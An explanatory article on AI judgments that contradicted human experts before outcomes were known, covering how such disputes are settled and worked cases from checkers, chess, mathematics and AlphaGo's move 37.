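# AI Judgments That Contradicted Human Experts Before the Outcome Was Known

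## What counts as a case and what can settle one

Artificial intelligence systems now recommend moves in board games, forecast the paths of storms, mark suspicious patches on X-rays and write mathematical proofs. Their output sometimes contradicts what human experts in these fields believe. Often the experts can check the output immediately, but in a smaller number of cases nobody can, and the disagreement lasts until later events show who was right. Such cases have occurred in checkers, chess, Go, protein structure, hurricane forecasting, medicine and mathematics. People often cite them when arguing about how far to trust a system whose reasons they cannot follow.

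A contested judgment is a move, prediction or claim by an AI system that competent experts thought wrong, or would not have made, when the system issued it. Suppose a taxi driver with twenty years' experience in a city plans to take the ring road to the airport. Her navigation app estimates that the ring road will take fifty minutes and recommends the back streets. She has never known the ring road to take more than twenty-five at that hour, so she ignores the app and spends most of an hour behind an overturned lorry. The app's estimate was a contested judgment. Settling evidence is whatever later shows who was right. Here it was the jam, which vindicated the estimate, though a clear road would have refuted it.

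Many AI systems are more accurate than people on average, but this does not mean that they contradicted experts on any particular judgment. A model can cut the mean error of a season's temperature forecasts by a tenth by coming slightly closer each day, without issuing one forecast that a meteorologist would object to. Conversely, a model that does worse than the experts overall will still be right in some of its disagreements with them. A surprising result does not count as a contradiction if specialists had no firm view of the question before the system answered it.

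### Settling evidence, from firmest to weakest

Proof and exhaustive calculation are the strongest ways to settle a case. A tablebase is a database that holds the exact result of every position with few pieces left in a game such as chess or checkers, and its entries override any grandmaster's opinion. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a proof written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how a separate program, Comparator, can withstand even deliberate attempts to cheat. It compiles the AI's proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the statement the researchers wrote down, rejects any extra assumption and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Readers must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation around them.

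Even so, a checked proof can mislead, because it settles only the statement that someone typed in. The kernel cannot check whether that statement captures the problem mathematicians cared about, which *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses is a separate question. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from the questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them depends on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

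A proof that no computer has checked is much less reliable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

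A physical event can also settle a case. A hurricane's landfall, for example, settles a disagreement about where it would come ashore. But many forecasts are probabilities, and a single event is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives landfall a 30% chance and the storm comes ashore, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. A forecast can also change the outcome, because a warning may lead people to prevent what it predicted, and then it looks like a false alarm.

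A better measurement, such as a biopsy after an ambiguous scan, ranks below an event because the measurement can also be wrong. Studies of diagnostic accuracy normally assume that the reference test is perfect, so they count every disagreement as an error by the new test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that this assumption is rarely true. A biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, for instance. Treating an imperfect reference test as perfect can make the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to fail on the same patients.

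Running a third test on the disputed cases is a natural way to settle them, but it can bias the results in favor of the new test. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a new laboratory system for detecting respiratory infections, the new system and the established one disagreed 86 times. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of those disagreements, or 64%. The investigators still did not reclassify any results, because the third test was itself fallible and they had used it only where the first two differed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, advises against retesting only the disagreements because it produces biased estimates. Such retesting can turn some of the new test's apparent errors into successes, but it never exposes the patients whom both tests got wrong, so the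 new test's score can rise but never fall.

The verdict of a later, stronger judge, such as a panel of specialists, a better game program, or several AI models voting, is weaker evidence still. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers cases where two doctors disagree and an adjudicator decides. A different adjudicator might have decided otherwise, so the ruling should count as one more expert opinion, not as the truth.

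Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two. By the standard formula for *n* votes with average correlation *r*, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Better models do not clearly solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of AI judge and found that their errors still coincided when each vendor's higher tier did the judging. A stronger judge descended from the system in dispute may therefore repeat its mistake with more confidence.

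The result of a game is weak evidence about any one move in it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, won the game in which it played move 37, but a winner can also play poor moves, and a win depends partly on the loser's errors. AlphaGo's own estimate of its chance of winning from a position can't settle whether the move was good either, because it comes from the system whose move is in question.

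People also struggle to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes, and made clear that the subjects knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. The subjects rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692, found the same bias.

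### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Before any evidence arrives, the probability that the model is right and the expert wrong on a yes/no question depends only on *m*, the share of such questions the model gets right, and *e*, the share the expert gets right. This assumes for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

On a yes/no question, two parties who are both wrong have given the same answer. They can therefore disagree in only two ways. Either the model is right and the expert wrong, which happens with probability *m*(1 − *e*), or the expert is right and the model wrong, which happens with probability *e*(1 − *m*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the model is right, given that it disagrees:

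[*m*/(1 − *m*)] ÷ [*e*/(1 − *e*)]

This means dividing the model's odds of being right by the expert's. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is paired first with a model that is right 95% of the time, then with one that is right 80% of the time. The outcomes over a thousand questions are as follows.

| | Model at 95% | Model at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 720 |
| Only the model right | 95 | 80 |
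| Only the expert right | 45 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Model right when they disagree | 95 of 140 (68%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |

A model that makes half as many errors as the expert is still wrong in about a third of their disputes. The weaker model is less accurate than the expert, but it is right in nearly a third of the cases where they disagree.

Those percentages average over both directions of disagreement, but the direction matters a great deal when one answer is rare. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives the general rule for independent judges, which weights each vote by the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right and adds a term for how common each answer is. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in a hundred, and that the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 90%, for the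 sick and the healthy alike. Among 100,000 people, the model will flag 4,550 whom the expert clears, and only 95 of them, about 2%, will be ill. When the expert suspects disease and the model does not, the model is right more than 99% of the time. Across both kinds of disagreement, the model is right 68% of the time.

Real cases also depart from the assumption that the model and the expert err independently. A blurred image is hard for both, and a model that learned from experts' labels may have learned their mistakes. Let *c* be the share of questions that both get right. The model's odds of being right in a dispute are then (*m* − *c*)/(*e* − *c*), and shared errors make *c* larger than it would be under independence. Disagreements become rarer, and the more accurate party is right in a larger share of them. If the 95% model and the expert are both right on 880 questions in a thousand instead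 of 855, they disagree 90 times instead of 140, and the model is right in 78% of the disputes. A similar overlap would lower the 80% model's share below 31%. The questions on which both are wrong rise from 5 to 30, but collections of contested judgments omit them because they produce no dispute.

### Famous cases and their denominators

The table also shows why a list of famous cases doesn't show how often a system is right when it disagrees with experts. A list of only the weaker model's 80 vindications would contain 80 true stories of a machine outdoing an expert, even though the expert is much the better judge. Such collections form without any dishonesty, because when experts call a move absurd and it loses the game, people remember it as a blunder or forget it.

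Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied a closely related problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters. The ideal forecaster used everything that anyone could know in advance. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast for no good reason. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. If the public examines forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is therefore to always predict one. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) identifies two recent studies of AI weather models, by Olivetti and Messori (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2026), that still scored forecasts only when an extreme event had occurred.

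Lerch and colleagues also solve this problem by sorting cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. For contested judgments, this means including every comparable occasion on which the system and the experts disagreed, whether the system turned out to be right or wrong. With that set as the denominator, one can calculate how often the system was right instead of relying on an anecdote. The set works best if somebody fixes it before the outcomes are known.

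Mathematics in 2026 shows why it matters to report failures as well as successes. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that, in the evidence on AI, "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, at a cost of under $2,000 each, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving. The October release of 722 manuscripts was better in this respect, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to publish statistics on the problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company attempted about 4,000. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, or roughly one in eleven of those attempted.

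Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems before testing any models. They picked 68 of Erdős's open problems for interest and difficulty, gave five AI models one attempt at each with a budget of $300, and accepted only proofs that passed the Lean check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Repeated attempts and larger budgets brought the same model's total to five, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. A success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts and the budget are also reported.

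These denominators count attempts at open problems, not disagreements with experts. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures within the budget. It proved one, as conjectured, and disproved the other, which Erdős and his co-authors had suspected was true. Only the disproof went against expert opinion. To count such cases properly, someone has to record what experts expect before the answer is known.

### Deference, override and calibration

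When a model and an expert disagree, deference means acting on the model's judgment because the model made it, without being able to check the reasons. An override is an expert's decision to act against the model's judgment. The taxi driver overrode her app. If she had taken the back streets only because the app recommended them, she would have deferred to it and never learned about the lorry.

Neither policy is always right, and choosing case by case requires the ability to tell when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing a person the AI's advice, which they accept or reject, with having the person and the AI judge separately and using a tiebreaker when they disagree. When the people were accurate and the AI was poor, advice could compete with separate judgment only if people were generally sceptical of it and could reliably spot "the rare instances in which the AI was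 right and they were wrong".

A model's stated confidence helps a person only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives 70% on many questions, it is right on about 70% of them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measures calibration for people and an AI judging whether a pictured blood cell is a blast, an immature cell that can indicate leukaemia. It fits a curve that converts each stated probability into the frequency with which the cell really was a blast. The difference between the stated probability and that frequency shows the direction and size of the error.

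Calibration is an average over all questions, however, and a model can be less accurate on the ones where an expert disagrees with it. If the 95% model from the table gives 95% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated over the thousand questions. Yet it is right on 99% of the questions where the expert agrees with it and 68% of those where she disagrees. The 95% figure leaves out the evidence her opinion provides, so it is the wrong number to use when deciding whether to defer to the model in a dispute.

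## Disputed moves in checkers and chess

Disputes over moves in checkers and chess have clearer answers than disputes in most fields, because every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly (a win for one side or a draw). A move is a mistake if it worsens that value for the player who made it, whatever happens later in the game. For most chess positions, however, computing the value is far beyond people and machines, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out. Players and programs have to estimate it, and their estimates sometimes conflict.

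### Chinook's tenth move

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister, dominated checkers for 45 years, losing only seven of the thousands of games he played in that time (Schaeffer, 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, led the team behind the checkers program Chinook. In December 1990, Tinsley played an exhibition match against Chinook in Edmonton, winning one game and drawing 13 (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996, *Chinook*).

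Tinsley's win came in the tenth game, with Schaeffer making Chinook's moves at the board. When Schaeffer played the program's tenth move, which Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) gives as g1-h2, Tinsley looked up in surprise and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead, and its evaluation showed that it had an advantage. Several moves later the evaluation had dropped to equality, then it favored Tinsley, and eventually Schaeffer's team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by move 11 he had seen through to the end of the game and knew he would win. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

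A search-based checkers or chess program looks ahead a certain distance, scores the positions it reaches by rules of thumb, and picks the move with the best score against the opponent's best replies. A defeat beyond that distance doesn't affect the choice unless the rules of thumb reflect an early sign of it. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and overcoming it by searching further ahead takes a great deal of computation. Even if each position offered only two moves worth considering, looking twenty moves ahead would produce about a million lines of play, and looking sixty ahead would produce about a billion billion.

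Chinook could have made a mistake later in the game, so the loss alone does not show that the tenth move was bad. But Tinsley objected to the move immediately, before later play could have influenced him, and the program's own evaluation eventually came to match his. That evaluation is much harder to dismiss because it counted against the program's own move. The evidence still falls short of proof, because Schaeffer gives the figure of sixty moves without the analysis behind it. Tinsley's remark is also the kind that people remember because it came true.

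In 1990, Tinsley's judgment deserved trust even though Schaeffer had no way to check his reasons. Schaeffer asked him several times what made him so strong and never got an adequate answer, since Tinsley simply "knew" the right move. Schaeffer attributed this to the decades Tinsley had spent analyzing everything from grandmaster games to games between novices.

Chinook misjudged a position in one of the two games it won against Tinsley in London in August 1992, in a match that Tinsley won by four wins to two, with 33 draws. The Spectator (1992) reports that Tinsley's tenth move in that game was a mistake and that he regretted it almost immediately. He wished he had played e7-f6. Chinook's evaluation gave the program a very slight edge even after that move, but later analysis slightly favored Tinsley.

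### Two bishops against a knight

The accepted verdict on a rare chess ending, king and two bishops against king and knight, also rested on experience. It goes back to *Chess Studies* (1851), in which Kling and Horwitz held that the bishops usually win, but that the defender can draw by settling the king and knight into a particular formation near a corner. Chess players call this a fortress, meaning a set-up that the stronger side cannot break.

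*A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), by John Roycroft, describes how this verdict was overturned. It appeared in EG, the chess endgame magazine he edited. Every authority since 1851 had agreed with Kling and Horwitz. In 1972 Roycroft had shown that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner, but it seemed to him that the defender could set up the same formation in another corner. Then Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories wrote to ask which five-piece ending his chess computer, Belle, should examine, and Roycroft had no doubt that it should be this one.

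Thompson's method was to build a tablebase for the ending. The program that builds one works backwards from checkmate:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Five pieces on 64 squares allow at most 64⁵ arrangements, or about 1.07 billion. In endings without pawns, rotations and reflections of the board cut the work to roughly an eighth.
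2. It marks every position in which the side to move is in checkmate as a loss in zero moves.
3. It looks for positions from which the side to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent. One such move is enough to make the position a win.
4. It looks for positions from which every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent. Such a position is a loss.
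5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a complete pass marks nothing new. Whatever remains is a draw, because neither side can force a win from it.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve the smaller endings first and look up their results.

The ending of king and rook against king shows how the program applies these steps without estimating anything. If the black king is on b8, the white king on b6 and the white rook on h8, with Black to move, Black is checkmated, so step 2 marks the position as lost. If the rook is on h1 instead and White is to move, White can play it to h8 and reach that lost position, so step 3 marks this as a win in one. If the black king is on a8, with the white pieces still on b6 and h1 and Black to move, the only legal move is to b8. That leads to the win in one, so step 4 marks the position as lost. If the white king is on c6 instead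 and White is to move, White can reach this lost position by moving the king to b6, so the next pass marks a win in two.

Belle found that the bishops win, even against the fortress, from almost every position apart from some exceptional short draws. The longest win takes 66 moves without a capture. White first needs 11 or 12 moves to free the bishops. The defender then heads for the fortress, and White forces the king and knight out into the open, as Roycroft had shown was possible. The next 23 or so moves, which Roycroft described as having "excruciating slowness and mystery", were new to everyone. During them, the defender repeatedly comes close to rebuilding the fortress but fails. White wins the knight in the last dozen or so moves.

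The same calculation both contradicted the experts and settled the question, so the remaining doubt was whether the program contained a mistake. Roycroft warned against trusting computers blindly in relatively unexplored territory. He asked Thompson for output listing, before each move, every alternative that led to an equally long solution, and after studying it he found the demonstration convincing. Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a later note on a change to the code of the chess engine Stockfish, states that tablebases also give White a win, in 45 moves from the position that players had taken for a draw. That fits Belle's longest line, in which the defender reaches the fortress on move 21 and White needs 66 moves in all. The same note reports that as late as 1981 the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman had listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw".

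The rules of chess also let a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the longest of Belle's wins exceed that limit. Roycroft counted this among the endings that called for an amendment to the rule. FIDE, the international chess federation, temporarily allowed extra moves in this ending and a few others, but in 1992 it went back to fifty moves for every position. A defender who reaches the fortress late enough can therefore still save the game. The tablebase settled whether White can force a win on the board, but not whether White can do so in a tournament game before Black can claim a draw.

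Tablebases now cover every chess ending with up to seven pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man built the first free set, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Each additional piece can multiply the number of positions by nearly 64, so disputes about positions with many pieces still depend on weaker evidence.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1997

The most famous disputed moves in chess come from the six-game match that IBM's computer Deep Blue played against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match, puts Kasparov's rating going into it at an all-time high of 2820. Two of the computer's moves, one in each of the first two games, unsettled people at the time, and later accounts have sometimes confused one move with the other.

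Kasparov won the first game in 45 moves. By move 44 he had two pawns within two squares of promotion, and Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 for no apparent purpose. Kasparov pushed one of the pawns, and the computer's team resigned. Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Nate Silver, a statistician who was writing a book on prediction, that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. The team fixed the bug before the second game, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

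Silver argued that the move had no reasoning behind it, but that Kasparov, unable to account for it, took it as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who retells the argument, says that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. Kasparov's own recollection fits the theory badly. In his memoir *Deep Thinking* (2017), he describes wondering, after the second game, how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well, which doesn't sound as if the first game had already awed him.

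The second game contained the move that led Kasparov to accuse IBM of cheating. He had left pawns where the computer could win them by advancing its queen. Programs of that period were notorious for grabbing material, and he expected Deep Blue to take the pawns and allow him a counterattack. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and, on move 37, placed its bishop on e4, which shut down his counterplay. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called it "an incredibly refined move". In a 2012 article for *Wired*, Klint Finley quoted that praise and attributed the move to Campbell's bug, but the bug occurred in the first game.

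The dispute was over where the bishop move came from, not whether it was good. Kasparov argued that no computer could have found it, so a human must have helped. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, ran the position through Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, three of the strongest programs of the time, and all of them chose the pawn exchange that prepared the bishop move. They rated the queen advance almost as highly, provided that White followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. Kasparov's own laptop engine slightly favored the bishop move within ten seconds, and in his memoir he conceded that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. Later engines' choices can't prove where the move came from in 1997, but they do show that a machine can find it without human help.

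Kasparov resigned that game on move 45, when Deep Blue's rook attacked his queen. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a forum user called Leto reproduces the memoir pages that explain why. Kasparov could have given up his bishop and chased the white king with his queen, but he decided this was hopeless without working it out. He reasoned that computers were at their best in long sequences of checks, so a machine that had played so powerfully would never have passed up simple ways to avoid a draw and then walked its king into one.

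The next day, on the way to lunch, Kasparov's assistants told him that the final position was a draw. If Black moves the queen to e3, White's king cannot escape the checks, and the game ends by repetition. Chess players following the game online had worked this out overnight using their own engines. On the previous move, Deep Blue had answered a check by moving its king toward the center instead of into the corner, and Kasparov had taken this as a sign that the king was safe there.

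Kasparov had deferred to a judgment that he only inferred from the machine's moves. Deep Blue's bishop move a few moves earlier justified some of that trust. But the move was evidence of good positional play, and he treated it as evidence that the computer had calculated a particular sequence of checks to the end. The drawing line was also difficult. The Independent reported in 1997 that one computer had found an apparent refutation, and that further analysis rescued Black with a quiet pawn move, which made a queen check possible many moves later. A program of the time could miss such a distant point for the same reason that Chinook had missed its loss in 1990.

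There is strong evidence, but no proof, that the position was drawn. During the third game, C. J. Tan of the IBM team announced on stage that the team had given the queen move to Deep Blue, which evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes. Like Chinook's falling evaluation, this result was unfavorable to the program's own side. Twenty years later, a contributor to the forum thread collected the published analysis, checked the main lines and found that they all led to draws. Another regular contributor still disagreed. The position has far more than seven pieces, so no tablebase can settle the question.

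### Chess engines measured against tablebases

Engines have improved enormously since 1997, but they still make mistakes. When a strong engine plays a copy of itself, sometimes White wins and sometimes Black does. Haque, Husna and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that the starting position has only one true value, so the engine must have erred in at least some of those games. With tablebases, researchers can count an engine's errors across every position of a given type, including those nobody thought interesting. This lets them calculate an error rate, which stories like Tinsley's can't provide.

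Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) studied Leela Chess Zero in *On the Road to Perfection*. Leela is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Leela's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A search guided by the network then explores the moves. Engineers use the term "raw network" for the network playing its highest-probability move without the search.

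The researchers took the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces and kept the positions in which a player could go wrong, about 20.7 million in all. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was as good as a fast one. They tested a strong network and a weak one from early in training, each with and without a search of 400 simulations, a small amount by the standards of serious play. Adding up the results for the nine endings gives these totals:

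| | Mistakes by the raw network | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network alone errs in about one in 435 positions, and with a little search in about one in 29,000. Those rates are low, but these are among the simplest positions in chess, with at most four pieces on the board including the kings. The error rate is also higher in rarer kinds of position. In the ending of queen against rook, draws make up only 3.4% of the positions, and the network without search errs on 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. The researchers also found that the network made more mistakes at depths, measured in moves to checkmate, where there were fewer positions. Search eliminated the mistakes in positions close to a decision but left some in deeper ones. A person who knew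 only the average error rate would therefore trust the engine too much in unusual positions.

A second study, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), compared the networks of two leading engines on endings of three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 chose a wrong move in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. These figures understate how well the engines play, especially Stockfish, whose small network is designed for speed inside a deep search. With a search of 400 nodes, both made far fewer mistakes on the four endings that the researchers retested.

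The raw networks make some errors that a human rarely would. In the ending of queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network threw away the win in 2,388 of about 932,000 winning positions, or about one in 390. In 87% of those 2,388 positions, its pieces were attacking the pawn. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players do not usually miss the chance to take such a pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king. A human player would be right to override the network there, even though its error rate in this ending is low.

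More search usually helps, but a moderate amount can make a move worse. To see why, it helps to know how Leela's search divides its effort. At each step it explores the move *a* for which *Q*(*a*) + *U*(*a*) is highest. *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has examined after that move. *U*(*a*) is a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has so far neglected. In its simplest form it is:

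*U*(*a*) = *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations run on it, *N* is the total number of simulations so far, and *c* is a constant. As a move receives more simulations, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on *Q*. Wrong values from the network can therefore mislead the search until it goes deep enough to correct them.

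In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, pushing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. The raw network correctly ranks the pawn move first, with a probability of 0.356 against 0.348 for the king move. But it assigns a higher value to the position after the king move, 0.146 against 0.105. Because of that error, the engine plays the king move when search is switched on, at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. From about 1,500 simulations, the search puts more and more of its effort into the pawn move. At 2,200 the pawn move's average value rises sharply, since the search has gone deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onward the engine plays it.

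Another position is worse because the network is wrong from the start. Two king moves win, and a third, to c3, only draws. The network gives the drawing move the highest probability and a value of 0.91, close to a certain win. That move still has the highest average value after 6,000 simulations, and the engine does not switch to a winning move until about 12,000. Someone who checked at 1,600 and 6,000 simulations would have seen the same choice both times and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation.

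Go has no such tablebases because its positions do not become simpler as a game goes on, but mathematicians can solve certain endgames exactly. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) found that the Go program KataGo won only 90.8% of its games against an exact solver from positions it should always have won.

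## AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

No calculation like Belle's can settle whether a move in the middle of a Go game was good. AlphaGo played its famous and disputed move 37 in Seoul on March 10, 2016, in the second game of a match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing a surprising move 78.

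### Territory and the shoulder hit

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones don't move once placed. A player captures a stone, or a connected group, by filling every empty point next to it. Empty points that a player surrounds count as that player's territory. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White received 7.5 extra points in this match.

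Territory near the edge of the board takes the fewest stones to enclose, because the edge forms one side of the enclosure. Players number the lines inward from the edge. A row of stones on the third line secures the two points beneath each stone. A row on the fourth line can enclose three points per stone and has more influence over the center, but it leaves an opponent more room to invade underneath.

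In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the center. The opponent usually extends along the line and gains territory, while the player who made the hit builds a wall facing the center. This is a normal trade against a third-line stone, but against a fourth-line stone each extension gives the opponent three points instead of two, and most professionals in 2016 thought that was too much territory to give up. Move 37 was a shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone, so AlphaGo's stone stood on the fifth line.

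### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A game of Go lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play. AlphaGo examined a tiny fraction of them, using a search guided by two kinds of neural network. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) explains the search and the networks in the terms she uses to teach machine learning at Cornell University.

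A policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind trained its first one, the imitation network, to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. It then had a copy play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the copy to make the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Without search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program.

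The value network takes a position and estimates the win rate. Nobody has data on the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, so DeepMind had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each game. An estimate of 70% therefore means the improved policy network would win about 70% of the time if it played both sides from that position. It doesn't directly measure AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee.

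During a game, AlphaGo repeated the following cycle many thousands of times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed promising moves until it reached a position it had barely examined.
2. It ran the imitation network on that position to get a probability for each next move.
3. It scored the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.
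4. It used the score to update the average value of every move along the path.

It then played the move with the most simulations. To choose which moves to follow in step 1, it used a rule of the same form as Leela's in chess, which adds a bonus to each move's average value in proportion to the network's probability for that move. As a result, the search initially gives few simulations to moves that strong humans rarely play. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets the same bonus as a move with a probability of 20% that has already received 1,999 simulations. The search can still find the unusual move, but usually only after exploring the obvious ones, and it keeps exploring the move only if the resulting positions score well.

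### The reaction to move 37

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone for move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if he had been given the wrong position. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some viewers thought the move must be a glitch. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move.

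In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player relayed a report that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and some of his colleagues had laughed at a move, apparently this one, and called it the work of a mid-ranking professional. Another player disagreed, pointing out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played similar moves as high as the sixth line, and thought he would have approved of this one. So the idea was not entirely new to human players in 2016.

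DeepMind's engineers later estimated the chance that a human would have played move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page about the program, describes this as the chance "of being used", without saying by whom. Dean explains that the figure came from the imitation network, so it measures how rarely strong players would choose the move, not whether the move is good. The same network would give a tiny probability to a stone in the extreme corner, which is nearly useless that early in a game. The figure is better evidence of what experts would have done than the reactions of a few commentators, so it does establish that the move was a contested judgment.

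Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37, and he eventually resigned the game. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

### What later engines make of the move

AlphaGo's win doesn't show that move 37 was good, and professionals disagreed about why Lee lost. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had only a minute for each move. According to a post in emeraldemon's thread, Kim Myungwan, a professional on the American broadcast, found hardly any mistakes by Lee. If Yoo was right, AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary move 37.

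DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, makes a stronger claim in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). He writes that the move "proved to be decisive", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But the stone could have been useful without being necessary. The claim that it was decisive requires evidence that AlphaGo's other options at move 37 were worse.

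Later programs can compare those options. The most widely used is KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any human. David Wu, its main developer, says that the policy network in a recent version gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. The move is therefore one of the first that KataGo considers. The 25% is not directly comparable with the 1 in 10,000, because AlphaGo's imitation network learned to predict the moves of strong humans, whereas KataGo's network learned to predict which moves its own search will favor.

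Wu also says that the evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. Wu, a strong amateur, doubts that anyone could find the move by calculation alone, because it involves no critical sequence to work out. Assessing it requires judging which positions will be better over the next 50 to 100 moves, which is why the commentators couldn't check it on the day.

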